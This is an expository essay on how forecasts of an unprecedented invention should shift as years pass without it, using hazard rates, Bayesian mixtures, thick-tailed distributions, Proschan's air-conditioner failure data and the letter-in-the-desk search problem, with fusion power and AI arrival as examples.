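If the rate is k, the probability of t years without the event is e^(−kt). By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior density by this probability gives k²e^(−(40+t)k), which is the same curve with 40 + t in place of 40. The hazard rate becomes 3/(40 + t), and integrating the survival function gives a mean remaining time of (40 + t)/2.

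| Years without the event | Hazard rate per year | Mean years left | Median years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 6% | 25 | 13 |
| 20 | 5% | 30 | 16 |
| 60 | 3% | 50 | 26 |

The slip rate is always 1.5. This is one of Bradley's cases in which the remaining time grows linearly, and here the growth comes entirely from uncertainty about a constant hazard rate.

The prior has the same effect as past experience of three successes in 40 years of comparable attempts, and each year without the event adds a year of trying but no success. Few people who forecast an unprecedented invention have even that much experience, and those who have less should postpone their forecast dates faster.

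After 20 years without the event, the forecaster with the gamma prior expects another 30 years and the one with the easy and hard hypotheses expects another 49, though both began with a mean of 20. The difference comes from the low rates. The gamma prior gives less than 1% of its probability to rates below 1% a year, whereas the other forecaster gives 11% to a rate of exactly 1%. Two people can agree on the first forecast, agree that the hazard is constant, reason perfectly and still be 19 years apart two decades later. (Under the gamma prior the survival function falls as a power of time. Such Pareto tails, and the infinite means some of them have, belong to the next section.)

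### Proschan's air conditioners

The best-known data on this effect come from Frank Proschan's 1963 study of air-conditioning failures on Boeing 720 airliners. *acfail*, the documentation for a public copy of the data, lists 213 times between failures, in hours. Sources disagree on whether there were 13 or 17 units. Lindqvist (2005) explains in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* that there were 13 planes, but the analysis treated them as 17 systems because of major overhauls.

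Proschan wanted to explain why reliability data often show a falling failure rate. The longer a machine has run since its last repair, the less likely it seems to fail, which is odd for something that wears out. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) describes his analysis. He first tested each plane's record for a trend and found no significant trend when he combined the results. A similar test led him to accept an exponential distribution for the intervals on each plane, with a rate that could differ between planes. He then pooled the intervals from all the planes and tested whether they fit a single exponential distribution, using a test sensitive to a falling failure rate. The p-value was 0.007, so the pooled data would be very unlikely if all the planes had the same constant rate.

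The pooled failure rate falls because intervals from unreliable planes tend to end sooner. Soon after a repair, the pool contains intervals from both reliable and unreliable planes. Several hundred hours later, most of the intervals still running are from reliable planes. An engineer who didn't know which plane a unit came from could infer from a long run without failure that it was probably from a reliable plane.

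The data don't fit constant rates perfectly. Lindqvist later fitted a model that allows for differences between systems, non-exponential intervals and a trend over time. He confirmed that the intervals were close to exponential and that the systems differed. The multiplier on their failure rates, which averages one, had a variance of about 0.11, so the rates typically differed from the average by about a third. But he also found a slight trend (p = 0.022) towards more frequent failures as the systems aged. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models*, also study aircraft air-conditioning failures, using a model in which the intervals between failures can shorten or lengthen from one repair to the next. They find that, in the early cycles, replacement schedules with similar expected costs can carry quite different risks. Proschan's explanation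 still holds despite the trend Lindqvist found, since the systems do differ and pooling them does lower the apparent rate. If anything, the trend is a further reason not to read a falling pooled rate as a sign that machines are improving, because these machines were getting slightly worse.

### A change in the observer

Proschan had a population of planes, while a forecaster of fusion has only one problem. The same mathematics applies, with the forecaster's hypotheses about that problem in place of the planes. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, explains the falling rate without Bayes' rule by showing that the share of strong units in a mixed population grows. For a single problem, the probability that it was hard all along grows instead.

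Ord writes of such cases, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." Suppose the problem in the first example is hard, and a second forecaster knows this from the start. The second forecaster would say "100 years" at the start and again two decades later, while the first forecaster's estimate would rise from 20 to 49 years. The first estimate rises because that forecaster is gradually learning that the problem is hard, not because the problem has changed.

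A problem's own hazard rate can also fall. Researchers might try the most promising approaches first and be left with worse ones, or a government might cut the budget. Waiting times alone can't distinguish this from a mixture of problems with constant hazard rates. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) gives an example from human mortality, where the risk of death falls during childhood. The paper reproduces that fall exactly with a population in which each child's risk is constant and the children at higher risk die sooner. But it notes that the survival figures would be identical if each child's own risk declined with development.

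Lindqvist notes that statisticians can separate differences between machines from changes over time if they observe several failures of each machine, as Proschan did. Ord also suggests inspecting each object closely to find its particular hazard rate. The first commercial fusion plant can arrive only once, so forecasters can't observe it repeatedly. Inspection, in this case, means understanding the physics and engineering well enough to judge how hard the problem is.

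The distinction still has practical consequences. If the forecaster doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard after 20 years without the event, an experiment that settled this would change the expected wait from 49 years to either 10 or 100. If instead the hazard rate has fallen in a known way because the good ideas have run out, then even with the same survival function, no such experiment exists. A sponsor would want to pay for a diagnosis in the first case and for new ideas in the second.

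### Laplace's rule and Ord's uniform prior

Ord's paper on the Lindy effect traces the idea of an unknown constant rate to Pierre-Simon Laplace. In the early nineteenth century, Laplace considered how likely a run of events is to end, such as the run of days on which the sun has risen. He imagined an urn with an unknown fraction of black balls. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back before the next draw, and the first n are all white.

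If every fraction x of black balls from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the chance of n white balls in a row is the integral of (1 − x)^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 white balls in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that the next ball is white after n white balls. The chance that it is black is therefore 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

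For an invention that hasn't arrived in 20 yearly trials, the rule gives a 1/22 chance, or 4.5%, that it arrives in the next year. After 40 years without success, the chance is 1/42, or 2.4%. As Ord points out, the median further wait is about as long as the wait so far, even though the urn never changes.

The rule is a poor guide to the first few years. It gives a new invention a one in two chance of arriving in its first year, which is absurd for a fusion plant. Its forecasts also depend on the length of a trial. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the chance of success within the first year rises to 12/13. After 20 years without success, the choice hardly matters, since monthly trials give 4.7% for the next year and yearly trials give 4.5%. But at the start of a research programme, the forecast would depend mostly on an arbitrary choice of unit. Tom Davidson's model of AI timelines,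 discussed in a later section, changes both the starting point and the unit.

Ord removes the trials by letting time run continuously. The hazard rate k is constant, and every value from zero up to some maximum K is equally likely. Averaging e^(−kt) over those values gives

**S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).**

The term e^(−Kt) soon becomes negligible, leaving roughly 1/(Kt). This halves whenever t doubles, so after a long wait the median remaining time is about equal to the time already waited. The hazard rate falls roughly as 1/t, whatever the value of K. The mean wait under this prior is infinite for every K, so it can't be set to 20 years, but a maximum hazard rate of 20% a year gives a median of 8 years, as in the easy and hard example. After 20 years without the event, the median remaining time is about 21 years, compared with 15 for the easy and hard hypotheses.

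Ord shows that these results often hold even when the field is known to be speeding up. He lets the hazard rate rise as a power of time, kt^β, where the forecaster knows the exponent β but not the scale k, and again makes every k from zero to a maximum equally likely. For long waits, the survival function falls as 1/t^(β+1), which is faster than before but still slow enough for the remaining time to grow in proportion to the wait.

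For example, suppose β = 1, so that the hazard rate rises steadily from zero, and choose the maximum k so that the mean wait is 20 years. (With k at its maximum, the rate is about 16% a year in year 10.) A forecaster who knew k would expect less remaining time each year. One who doesn't know k sees the mean remaining time shrink from 20 years to 16 in year 9, then grow to 21 years by year 20 and 40 years by year 40. At first, the rising hazard shortens the forecast more than the growing evidence for a low k lengthens it. Later, the forecaster has ruled out most of the high values of k, and the second effect is larger. So a belief that progress is accelerating isn't enough to justify a countdown. The forecaster also needs a fairly good idea of how fast the field was moving at the start.

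### Where the lengthening stops

For the remaining time to keep growing in the long run, the possible rates must extend all the way down to zero. If the forecaster is sure that the rate is above some positive floor, the mean remaining time can't exceed the reciprocal of that floor. In the easy and hard example the lowest rate is 1% a year, so the mean approaches 100 years and stays there. It is 97 years after a wait of 60. By then the forecast behaves like the atom's, with a slip rate close to one. (Adding a hypothesis with a rate of exactly zero would mean that the event might never happen, which needs separate treatment.)

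The floor is easy to overlook because it has little effect on the first forecast. A forecaster who lists a few scenarios and gives the worst of them a rate of 1% a year will never expect a mean wait of more than a century, however long the problem goes unsolved. That limit may be justified, for example if a known method would work but is slow, or it may be an accident of where the forecaster stopped listing scenarios.

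The mean remaining time also stops lengthening if the hazard rate rises exponentially. Ord finds that the average survival function then has no thick tail, even with a uniform prior over the scale of the hazard. If the hazard grows by 5% a year under every hypothesis, the forecaster's average hazard eventually settles at 5% a year, so the mean remaining time settles at 20 years. Uncertainty about the scale still has some effect, since a forecaster who knew it would see the remaining time shrink towards zero.

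Human ageing is somewhat like this, because the risk of death rises roughly exponentially through adult life. *Exponential increase in mortality with age is a generic property* (2020) simulated a population whose members differed in how well they repaired damage and compared it with one whose members were all alike. The death rates were very similar until about age 75. After that, the mixed population's rate kept rising, but more slowly, because its more robust members tended to survive.

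The limit applies when the hazard rises exponentially under all the hypotheses. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, mixed an exponentially rising hazard with a constant one and found that the average could fall almost from the start. One of their examples gives the rising hazard a probability of 95% and the constant one 5%. If we set the unit of time so that the overall mean wait is 20 years, the rising hazard starts at 9.5% a year, and the constant one has a mean wait of about 210 years. The average begins to fall after little more than a year. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the rising hazard grows by only about half a percent of itself each year. But the same thing can happen to a forecaster who is nearly sure that progress is exponential and gives a small probability to its being stuck. If the event doesn't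 come, the probability that progress is stuck grows until it is the more likely hypothesis.

The expected remaining time barely lengthens if the forecaster already knows the rate fairly precisely. For gamma priors with a mean wait of 20 years, the mean remaining time after t years without the event is 20 + t/(a − 1), where a is the shape and a larger shape means a narrower prior. With a shape of 3, the uncertainty about the rate (its standard deviation) is 58% of its average, and 20 years without the event add 10 years to the remaining time. If the uncertainty were about 33%, which is how much the air conditioners' rates vary in Lindqvist's estimate, the same wait would add 2.5 years. At 10% uncertainty, it would add about ten weeks. Ord gives the example of human life tables, which draw on the lifespans of millions of people. Anyone who has seen them learns very little about human mortality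 from one more person's survival.

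## Thick tails: when a longer wait means a longer wait to come

As the years pass without the event, the expected wait grows without limit under the gamma prior but never exceeds 100 years under the easy and hard hypotheses. The hazard rate falls from the first day in both cases, but the two distributions differ in the tail, the probability each assigns to very long waits.

### Tails, hazard rates and remaining time

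A thick tail falls more slowly than any exponential. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines this by comparing the survival function S(t) with e^(−μt), the survival function for a constant hazard rate μ. The tail is thick if the ratio S(t)/e^(−μt) grows without limit for every positive μ, however small. The gamma prior has a thick tail because its survival function, (1 + t/40)^(−3), falls only as a power of time. The easy and hard mixture doesn't have one, because after a long wait nearly all its remaining probability belongs to the hard case and falls as e^(−0.01t). The ratio therefore shrinks to zero when μ is 0.5% a year.

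Writers often conflate this property with a falling hazard rate and a growing mean remaining time. Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate*, list all three among the literature's definitions of "heavy-tailed", warn that they are not equivalent, and choose the falling hazard rate. By that definition, the easy and hard mixture is heavy-tailed. Ord also uses the term this way, so he can say that all heavy-tailed distributions have growing remaining times. Under the definition used here, some heavy-tailed distributions don't, at least at first.

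A falling hazard rate does guarantee that the mean remaining time grows, since it keeps the slip rate above one. A thick tail guarantees this only in the long run. If the hazard rate of a thick-tailed distribution approaches a limit, that limit must be zero, and Nair and colleagues prove that the mean remaining time then grows without bound. Before then, the mean can shrink, as in their example of waiting for a train. The expected wait gets shorter until the timetabled arrival, but a passenger still waiting long afterwards should suspect a breakdown.

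| Distribution | Thick tail? | Hazard rate | Mean remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | Rises | Shrinks |
| Exponential | No | Constant | Constant |
| Easy or hard problem | No | Falls | Grows, but stays below 100 years |
| Lognormal | Yes | Rises, then falls | Shrinks, then grows without limit |
| Pareto | Yes | Falls | Grows without limit |

### Cook's late project

The Pareto distribution is the simplest case. John D. Cook, in *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take*, applies it to a project that is running late. He starts the clock at 1 and lets the probability that the project is still unfinished at time t be t^(−a), where a larger exponent a means a thinner tail. If the project is still unfinished at time t, the chance that it will also be unfinished at a later time u is (t/u)^a. The mean remaining time is the integral of this from t to infinity:

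**m(t) = t / (a − 1), for a greater than 1.**

The forecast date is t + t/(a − 1), or at/(a − 1), so it slips by **a/(a − 1)** years per year. Multiplying the hazard rate, a/t, by the expected remaining wait, m(t) = t/(a − 1), gives the same rate.

In Cook's example, a is 2 and the unit is a year. At year 1, the expected finish is year 2, one year away. If the project is still going at year 2, the expected finish is year 4, two years away. If it is still going at year 4, the expected finish is four years away. Cook says "the finish line is moving away from you". He adds that people should expect this but don't, because no one would believe such an estimate.

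The clock can't start at zero, because the hazard rate a/t would be infinite there. To begin with a forecast of 20 years and an exponent of 2, the clock must already read 20, as it might in a field where people have been trying for 20 years. After another 20 years without success, the expected wait is 40 years. (The gamma prior is the same kind of distribution, with an exponent of 3 and a clock that reads 40 at the first forecast.)

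The fusion dates Turchi remembers fit an exponent of 2 exactly, since the reactor was always as many years away as the programmes were old. This fit makes the dates consistent with each other but no more credible, because they still imply too high a hazard rate early on.

A column in Communications of the ACM describes a similar pattern in software development. Halfway through a late job, developers admit that it has overrun but still underestimate how much longer it will take. A thick tail would produce this result if the developers assumed the tail was thin and so expected the remaining time to shrink as they worked. Cook's forecaster allows for the thick tail, so the forecast t/(a − 1) is correct on average over all the projects still unfinished at time t, even though it keeps growing.

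Expecting a longer wait to come because the wait has already been long is correct only for someone who knows nothing but the time elapsed. Cook points out that a manager who knows the team has finished particular pieces of a project should use that information too.

### A countdown that turns around

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The distribution has a thick tail, but its hazard rate does not fall at first. If the mean is 20 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, the median is 12.1 years, and about two thirds of the probability lies between 4.5 and 33 years.

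Let z be the natural logarithm of 12.13/t, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Then the survival function is Φ(z), and the mean remaining time is 20 × Φ(z + 1)/Φ(z) − t.

| Years without the event | Chance of waiting this long | Hazard rate per year | Mean years left | Forecast date | Median years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 12.1 |
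| 3 | 92% | 5.5% | 18.6 | 21.6 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 81% | 6.6% | 18.9 | 23.9 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 58% | 6.8% | 20.6 | 30.6 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 31% | 5.7% | 24.8 | 44.8 | 13.6 |
| 60 | 5% | 3.4% | 40.0 | 100.0 | 22.7 |

In the first year, the forecast date slips by only about six weeks, so the event seems to be on schedule. The mean remaining time reaches its lowest point, 18.6 years, near year 3. By year 5 it has risen to 18.9 years, still below the original forecast. After 20 years without the event, the forecaster expects a longer wait than at the start.

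The mean remaining time starts to grow in year 3, well before the hazard rate peaks at 6.9% in year 7 or 8. It grows once the hazard rate exceeds 1 divided by the mean remaining time, which is about 5.4% a year at that point. Between year 3 and the peak, the chance of success in the next year is still rising, but each year without success rules out enough short waits to raise the average total wait by more than a year.

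Under a narrower lognormal, the expected date stays close to the original for longer. With the same mean of 20 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the mean remaining time after ten years is 11.8 years, so the date has slipped by less than two years. The mean remaining time then levels off at around ten years. It is 9.8 years at year 20, 9.7 at year 25, 10.3 at year 40 and 11.6 at year 60. A forecaster with these beliefs could justifiably say "about ten years away" for four decades. Few would ever have to, since the chance of waiting 40 years is only 5%, but a long run of identical forecasts doesn't require a constant hazard rate.

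### When the mean is infinite

In Cook's formula, the mean remaining time grows rapidly as the exponent falls toward 1, and it is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less.

To see why, suppose the exponent is exactly 1 and divide the future into periods that each double the clock reading, from t to 2t, from 2t to 4t, and so on. Each period is twice as long as the one before, but the chance of still waiting is half as great, so each adds the same amount to the mean, about 0.69t. There are infinitely many periods, so the sum is infinite. With an exponent of 2, each period adds half as much as the one before, and the sum is finite. With an exponent below 1, each period adds more than the one before.

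With an exponent of 1, the event is certain to happen eventually, even though the mean wait is infinite. The chance of still waiting shrinks to zero, but too slowly for the mean to be finite.

The mean then can't be used to measure forecast creep, because it is infinite on the day of the first forecast and still infinite 50 years later. The median can be used, because for a Pareto distribution with any positive exponent a, the median remaining time is finite and equals t × (2^(1/a) − 1).

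| Exponent a | Mean years left, as a multiple of t | Slip rate of the mean date | Median years left, as a multiple of t | Slip rate of the median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 0.88 | 1.88 |
| 1 | infinite | none | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | infinite | none | 3 | 4 |

The table also explains a confusion about the Lindy effect. People often state it as the rule that something will last as long again as it has lasted so far. Ord observes that this requires an exponent of 2 if "will last" refers to the mean and 1 if it refers to the median. No single Pareto distribution can satisfy both, so anyone who applies the rule to a technology has to choose between the mean and the median.

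### Cutting off the tail

A critic can object that all this depends on waits nobody has observed. No one has records of modern research programmes that lasted 200 years, let alone 1,000, so the probability of such waits comes entirely from the formula the forecaster chose. If those waits determine the mean, the mean is an artefact of that formula.

We can test this by ruling out waits above some limit and spreading their probability proportionally over the shorter waits. The next table does this for two Pareto distributions. One has an exponent of 2 and a mean of 20 years without a limit. The other has an exponent of 1, and its clock starts at 8.6 years, which gives it a mean of 20 years when the limit is 200.

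| Longest wait allowed (years) | Exponent 2: mean | Exponent 2: median | Exponent 1: mean | Exponent 1: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16.7 | 8.2 | 20.0 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 19.9 | 8.3 | 52.2 | 8.6 |
| No limit | 20.0 | 8.3 | infinite | 8.6 |

The critic is right about the mean. With an exponent of 2, less than 1% of the probability lies beyond 200 years, but removing it lowers the mean by 3.3 years. With an exponent of 1, the mean could be almost anything, depending on the limit, so a forecaster who says "twenty years" on this basis gets that figure only by choosing to stop at 200. The medians hardly move in either case. The lognormal is less sensitive, since the same limit lowers its mean only from 20 years to 19.3 and leaves its median at 12.1.

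The limit has a larger effect as the wait goes on. After 20 years without the event, the distribution with an exponent of 2 has a mean remaining time of 40 years without a limit and 28 years with a limit of 200 years. With a limit, the mean remaining time eventually shrinks, because a forecaster who has ruled out any wait over 200 years can expect at most 50 more years in year 150.

But the forecast still creeps. With an exponent of 1 and a limit of 200 years, the mean remaining time rises from 20 years to 37 over the first two decades without the event, and the median rises from 8 to 22. So the objection is a good reason to publish medians, or a whole distribution, when the tail may be very thick, but it doesn't show that the wait will get shorter.

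Even with data on dozens of comparable inventions, the mean remaining time would be very uncertain. The usual estimate of a Pareto exponent from n completed waits has a standard error of about a/√n, where a is the true exponent. If a is 1.3, it takes about 40 comparable inventions to reduce the error to 0.2. Exponents of 1.1 and 1.5 would then both still be plausible. The mean remaining time is ten times the elapsed time if the exponent is 1.1, but only twice the elapsed time if it is 1.5. The medians are much closer together, at 0.88 and 0.59 times the elapsed time.

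It is also easy to mistake other distributions for thick-tailed ones. Nair and colleagues warn against the common method of plotting data on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line, and they report that later work refuted early claims of thick tails in the structure of the internet and the power grid. In an earlier post about how long technologies last, Cook replies to such doubts that any falling hazard rate would lead to the same qualitative conclusion. A falling hazard rate does mean that the expected remaining time grows with the wait, but it doesn't determine by how much, as the ceiling in the easy and hard mixture shows.

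### Why a technology might have a thick tail

Without data on very long waits, any argument for a thick tail has to be based on how the delays arise. Uncertainty about a constant hazard rate is enough to produce a thick tail if the possible rates extend down to zero, as they do under the gamma prior.

**Delays that multiply.** A lost shipment adds a fixed delay to a project, while a shortage of skilled staff lengthens every remaining stage in proportion. The sum of many independent delays roughly follows a bell curve, which has a thin tail. When delays multiply, their logarithms add, so the logarithm of the total roughly follows a bell curve and the total is roughly lognormal. Even moderate effects can produce a wide spread. If ten independent circumstances each either multiply or divide the duration by 1.37, the standard deviation of the log duration is about 1.

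In *σ-driven project management*, Bernhardsson (2022) assumes that the ratio of actual to estimated time for software projects is lognormal. If the estimate is a median and the log standard deviation is 1, half of the projects finish by the estimated time, 76% within twice that time and 92% within four times. With a log standard deviation of 1.4, the last two figures fall to 69% and 84%. He likens work with a high spread to a research lab.

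Suppose a team solves one problem a year, and each solution reveals a random number of new problems (Poisson-distributed, with a mean of 0.95). If the team starts with one problem, it will solve 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 problems on average, so the mean wait is 20 years. But the team has a 53% chance of finishing within two years, because the first solution may reveal no new problems, or just one whose solution reveals no more. It also has a 14% chance of still being at work after 20 years, and in that case the expected further wait is about 104 years.

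Strictly speaking, this tail isn't thick, because the hazard rate levels off at about 0.13% a year after many centuries. If each solution revealed one new problem on average instead of 0.95, the tail would be thick, with an exponent of one half and an infinite mean. The two cases are hard to tell apart over any period that matters to a planner.

If the team in this example can count its open problems, the time elapsed is irrelevant and the expected wait is 20 years for each open problem. Whenever only one problem is left, the correct forecast is 20 years, no matter how many times the team has been down to one problem before.

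A dependable trend is evidence for a thin tail. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies by pretending not to know what happened later. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a steady drift. Suppose a technology becomes useful once its cost has fallen to about a seventh of today's, and costs fall by about 10% a year, as those of solar modules have since 1980. The mean wait is then about 20 years. If random shocks typically change the cost by 15% a year, the mean remaining time levels off at about 4.5 years after a very long wait. A forecaster who isn't sure that the trend will continue would need to allow for much longer waits. (The tail in years also depends on how fast research effort grows, which a 2026 model of accelerating research addresses in a later section.)

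A reply under Cook's post suggests telling the cases apart by asking what would happen if the work took far too long. Some projects have a limit, because a manager would drop the feature causing the delay. In others, nothing prevents a six-month job from taking years. A commercial fusion plant seems closer to the second kind, since its builders can't drop the requirement that it produce power at a reasonable cost.

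### What forecast errors measure

The best evidence on the tail would be a large collection of predicted and actual arrival dates for inventions, but most studies of thick-tailed forecast errors measure something else.

In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, the mathematician Roger Cooke (2026) finds that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very thick tails. He uses simulated data to show that averages of such numbers may never settle down, because extreme values keep disrupting them. In that case, adding more experts makes the average forecast worse. He advises asking experts for probability distributions and combining those instead.

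The earlier paper *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) describes data of this kind from 40 panels. Their 698 experts made 10,189 forecasts of 586 quantities from their own fields whose true values are known. Cooke measures each error as the distance between the forecast and the true value, divided by the true value. This measure is unstable when the true value is close to zero, and for one tiny quantity the panel's average was wrong by eight orders of magnitude. But even among the 535 quantities with true values of at least 0.1, the average error kept growing as he included more of them.

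The method of combining forecasts greatly affected the size of the error. Across 49 panels, averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of 1,472 on this measure, where 1 means an error as large as the true value. Combining their distributions with equal weights and taking the median gave a mean error of 3.8, and giving more weight to experts with better records reduced it to 2.2.

This is strong evidence against averaging point forecasts, but weak evidence about arrival times. The quantities aren't arrival dates, and the error can be much larger when a forecast is too high than when it is too low. A forecast of 20 years for an invention that takes 2,000 has an error of 0.99, while a forecast of 2,000 years for one that takes 20 has an error of 99. For positive quantities, a forecast that is too low can never have an error above 1, so the enormous errors in Cooke's data must come from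 forecasts that were much too high, whereas forecast creep involves forecasts that were too low.

Some tails are also called "fat" without being thick as this section uses the word. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examined 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts and found clear evidence of fat tails almost everywhere. It fitted the errors with a family of curves whose shape parameter is 2 for a normal distribution and 1 for an exponential tail. Most of the fitted values were between 0.9 and 1.6. Only values below 1 count as thick here, so most of these errors have tails thicker than a normal distribution's but no thicker than an exponential's.

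Errors in time estimates are more relevant to the question. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) compares actual and estimated times for software tasks. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, but the mean was 1.81. If the ratios are lognormal, these two numbers imply a log standard deviation of about 1.09, close to the value of 1 in the example that turned around in year 3. Software tasks are small and familiar compared with a first fusion plant, so the spread for an unprecedented invention could well be wider. Such data also leave out unfinished and abandoned tasks, because these have no completion time to compare with the estimate.

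## When the event may never happen

An invention that nobody ever makes work has no completion date, like an abandoned software task. If a forecaster gives this outcome any probability, even 1%, the forecast has no finite mean wait. The forecaster instead needs the probability that the event ever happens and the mean wait if it does.

### Updating the chance of "ever"

Let p be the starting probability that the event ever happens, so that the probability of never is 1 − p. Let G(t) be the chance that an event which will happen eventually has still not happened by time t. The survival function is then S(t) = pG(t) + 1 − p, which levels off at 1 − p instead of falling to zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability after t empty years that the event will ever happen is

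**P(t) = pG(t) / (pG(t) + 1 − p).**

The same rule is simpler in odds. The odds that the event will ever happen start at p to 1 − p, and waiting until time t without seeing it multiplies them by G(t). A forecaster who starts at 80% has odds of 4 to 1. If the event is going to happen, it has a 50% chance of happening by its median date. If that date passes without it, the odds halve to 2 to 1, or 67%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Waiting without seeing the event can never raise this probability.

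The chance of success in the near future can still rise. The forecaster's hazard rate is P(t) multiplied by the hazard rate the event would have if it were certain to happen eventually. P(t) falls during the wait, but the other factor may rise faster.

"Never" can be treated as one more hypothesis in a mixture, with a hazard rate of zero. Waiting does little to distinguish it from a very low rate. Muehlhauser and Salamon made a similar point in 2012 about the 56 years since the first AI conference. If AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability of waiting that long would be only 0.3%. But the probability is about 76% if the expected wait is 200 years and almost 100% if it is two million, so the 56 years barely help to distinguish those two cases.

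### The letter in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, work through a small version of the problem. An assistant puts a letter in a desk 80% of the time and somewhere else 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, all equally likely to hold the letter. Someone searches them one by one and finds nothing.

This is easiest to solve by imagining two extra drawers that stand for "somewhere else". The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten places, eight of which the searcher can open. After the searcher opens i empty drawers, 10 − i places remain, and 8 − i of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore (8 − i)/(10 − i), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − i).

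| Empty drawers | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer | Mean number of drawers still to open, if it is in the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 4 |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 1 |

After seven empty drawers, the searcher should be more hopeful about the next drawer than at any earlier point, but less hopeful about the desk as a whole. A forecaster in this position could truthfully say that the event probably isn't coming, but that if it is, it is closer than ever.

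Both hopes fall if the searcher forgets which drawers they have opened and picks one at random each time. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk is still 61%, but the chance of finding it on the next try has dropped from 10% to 7.6%. The rise in the first case happens because the searcher is using up a limited number of places, so it applies to a research programme only if it is working through a limited list of approaches.

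The next drawer's chance also matters for deciding when to quit. If every drawer takes the same effort to open and the first was worth opening, the eighth is too, even though the search will probably fail. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where a researcher chooses each period which of several projects to fund, only one of which can succeed. Once the search starts, the best policy is to continue until the innovation is found, which may never happen. Continued funding is therefore weak evidence that the people in charge still expect to succeed.

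### What people make of it

Falk and colleagues gave such problems to 61 American undergraduates and high-school students. Each answered one question about the desk and one about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. One of the two questions asked about the long-term chance (is the letter in the desk at all?) and the other about the short-term chance (is it in the next drawer?). Thirty-five students answered that the long-term chance falls and 27 that the short-term chance rises, but only 12 got both directions right. None gave a correct set of numbers.

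About two thirds of the answers held one of the probabilities constant. Some students kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" wrote one. Others kept the chance for each unopened drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 points from the desk's total for every empty one, which gives 10% after seven empty drawers instead of the correct 33%. The researchers suspect that many students treated the probability as a fixed property of the desk, like its colour, when it described their own knowledge. Introductory statistics may have made this worse, because the students had learned that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and several compared the drawers to lotteries or births.

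The lesson about coins holds for the twenty-sided die only because the player knows the die has a 1 on it. If the die might be a misprint with no 1, every failed roll is evidence of a misprint.

A pre-college student who wasn't among the 61 solved both problems with the ten-places method, and the researchers built it into a new version of the question, in which the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked. In one survey, 18 of 54 people answered correctly. In another, 44% of 109 people got the long-term question right and 67% the short-term one. Nobody in either survey then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. The researchers' explanation is that a locked drawer is a visible place for the letter to be, while a bus that has stopped running has no later time slot to occupy. Forecasts of inventions are more like the bus problem, because a list of future years has no entry for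 "never", which makes that outcome easy to leave out.

### When should hope for AI turn down?

An online discussion from around 2011 applied the desk problem to AI. The person who started it supposed that their estimate of the chance of an AI takeoff within ten years would keep rising as technology improved. They asked whether the estimate should start to fall at some point if AI still hadn't arrived.

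Commenters answered with years in place of drawers and a 90% chance that AI would arrive at all. They disagreed about how to spread that 90% over time. The next table compares three choices, all starting in 2000 and all with a mean date of 2050 if AI arrives. The uniform version covers 2000 to 2100. The normal version has a standard deviation of 17 years, which one commenter derived from a survey whose median answers gave AI a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2050. (As the commenter admitted, the survey probably asked about AI arriving at all, so the fit is slightly off.)

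| Year, if AI has not arrived | Uniform: ever | Uniform: next 10 years | Normal: ever | Normal: next 10 years | Exponential: ever | Exponential: next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 90% | 9% | 90% | 1% | 90% | 16% |
| 2030 | 86% | 12% | 89% | 16% | 83% | 15% |
| 2050 | 82% | 16% | 82% | 36% | 77% | 14% |
| 2060 | 78% | 20% | 71% | 41% | 73% | 13% |
| 2080 | 64% | 32% | 26% | 20% | 65% | 12% |
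| 2090 | 47% | 47% | 8% | 6% | 60% | 11% |

The turning point depends on the choice of distribution. Under the uniform distribution, the chance of AI arriving within ten years rises until 2090 and then drops sharply, because the distribution rules out arrival after 2100. Under the normal distribution, the chance peaks around 2060. Under the exponential distribution, it falls from the first day, so the question's premise that there is a turning point is wrong.

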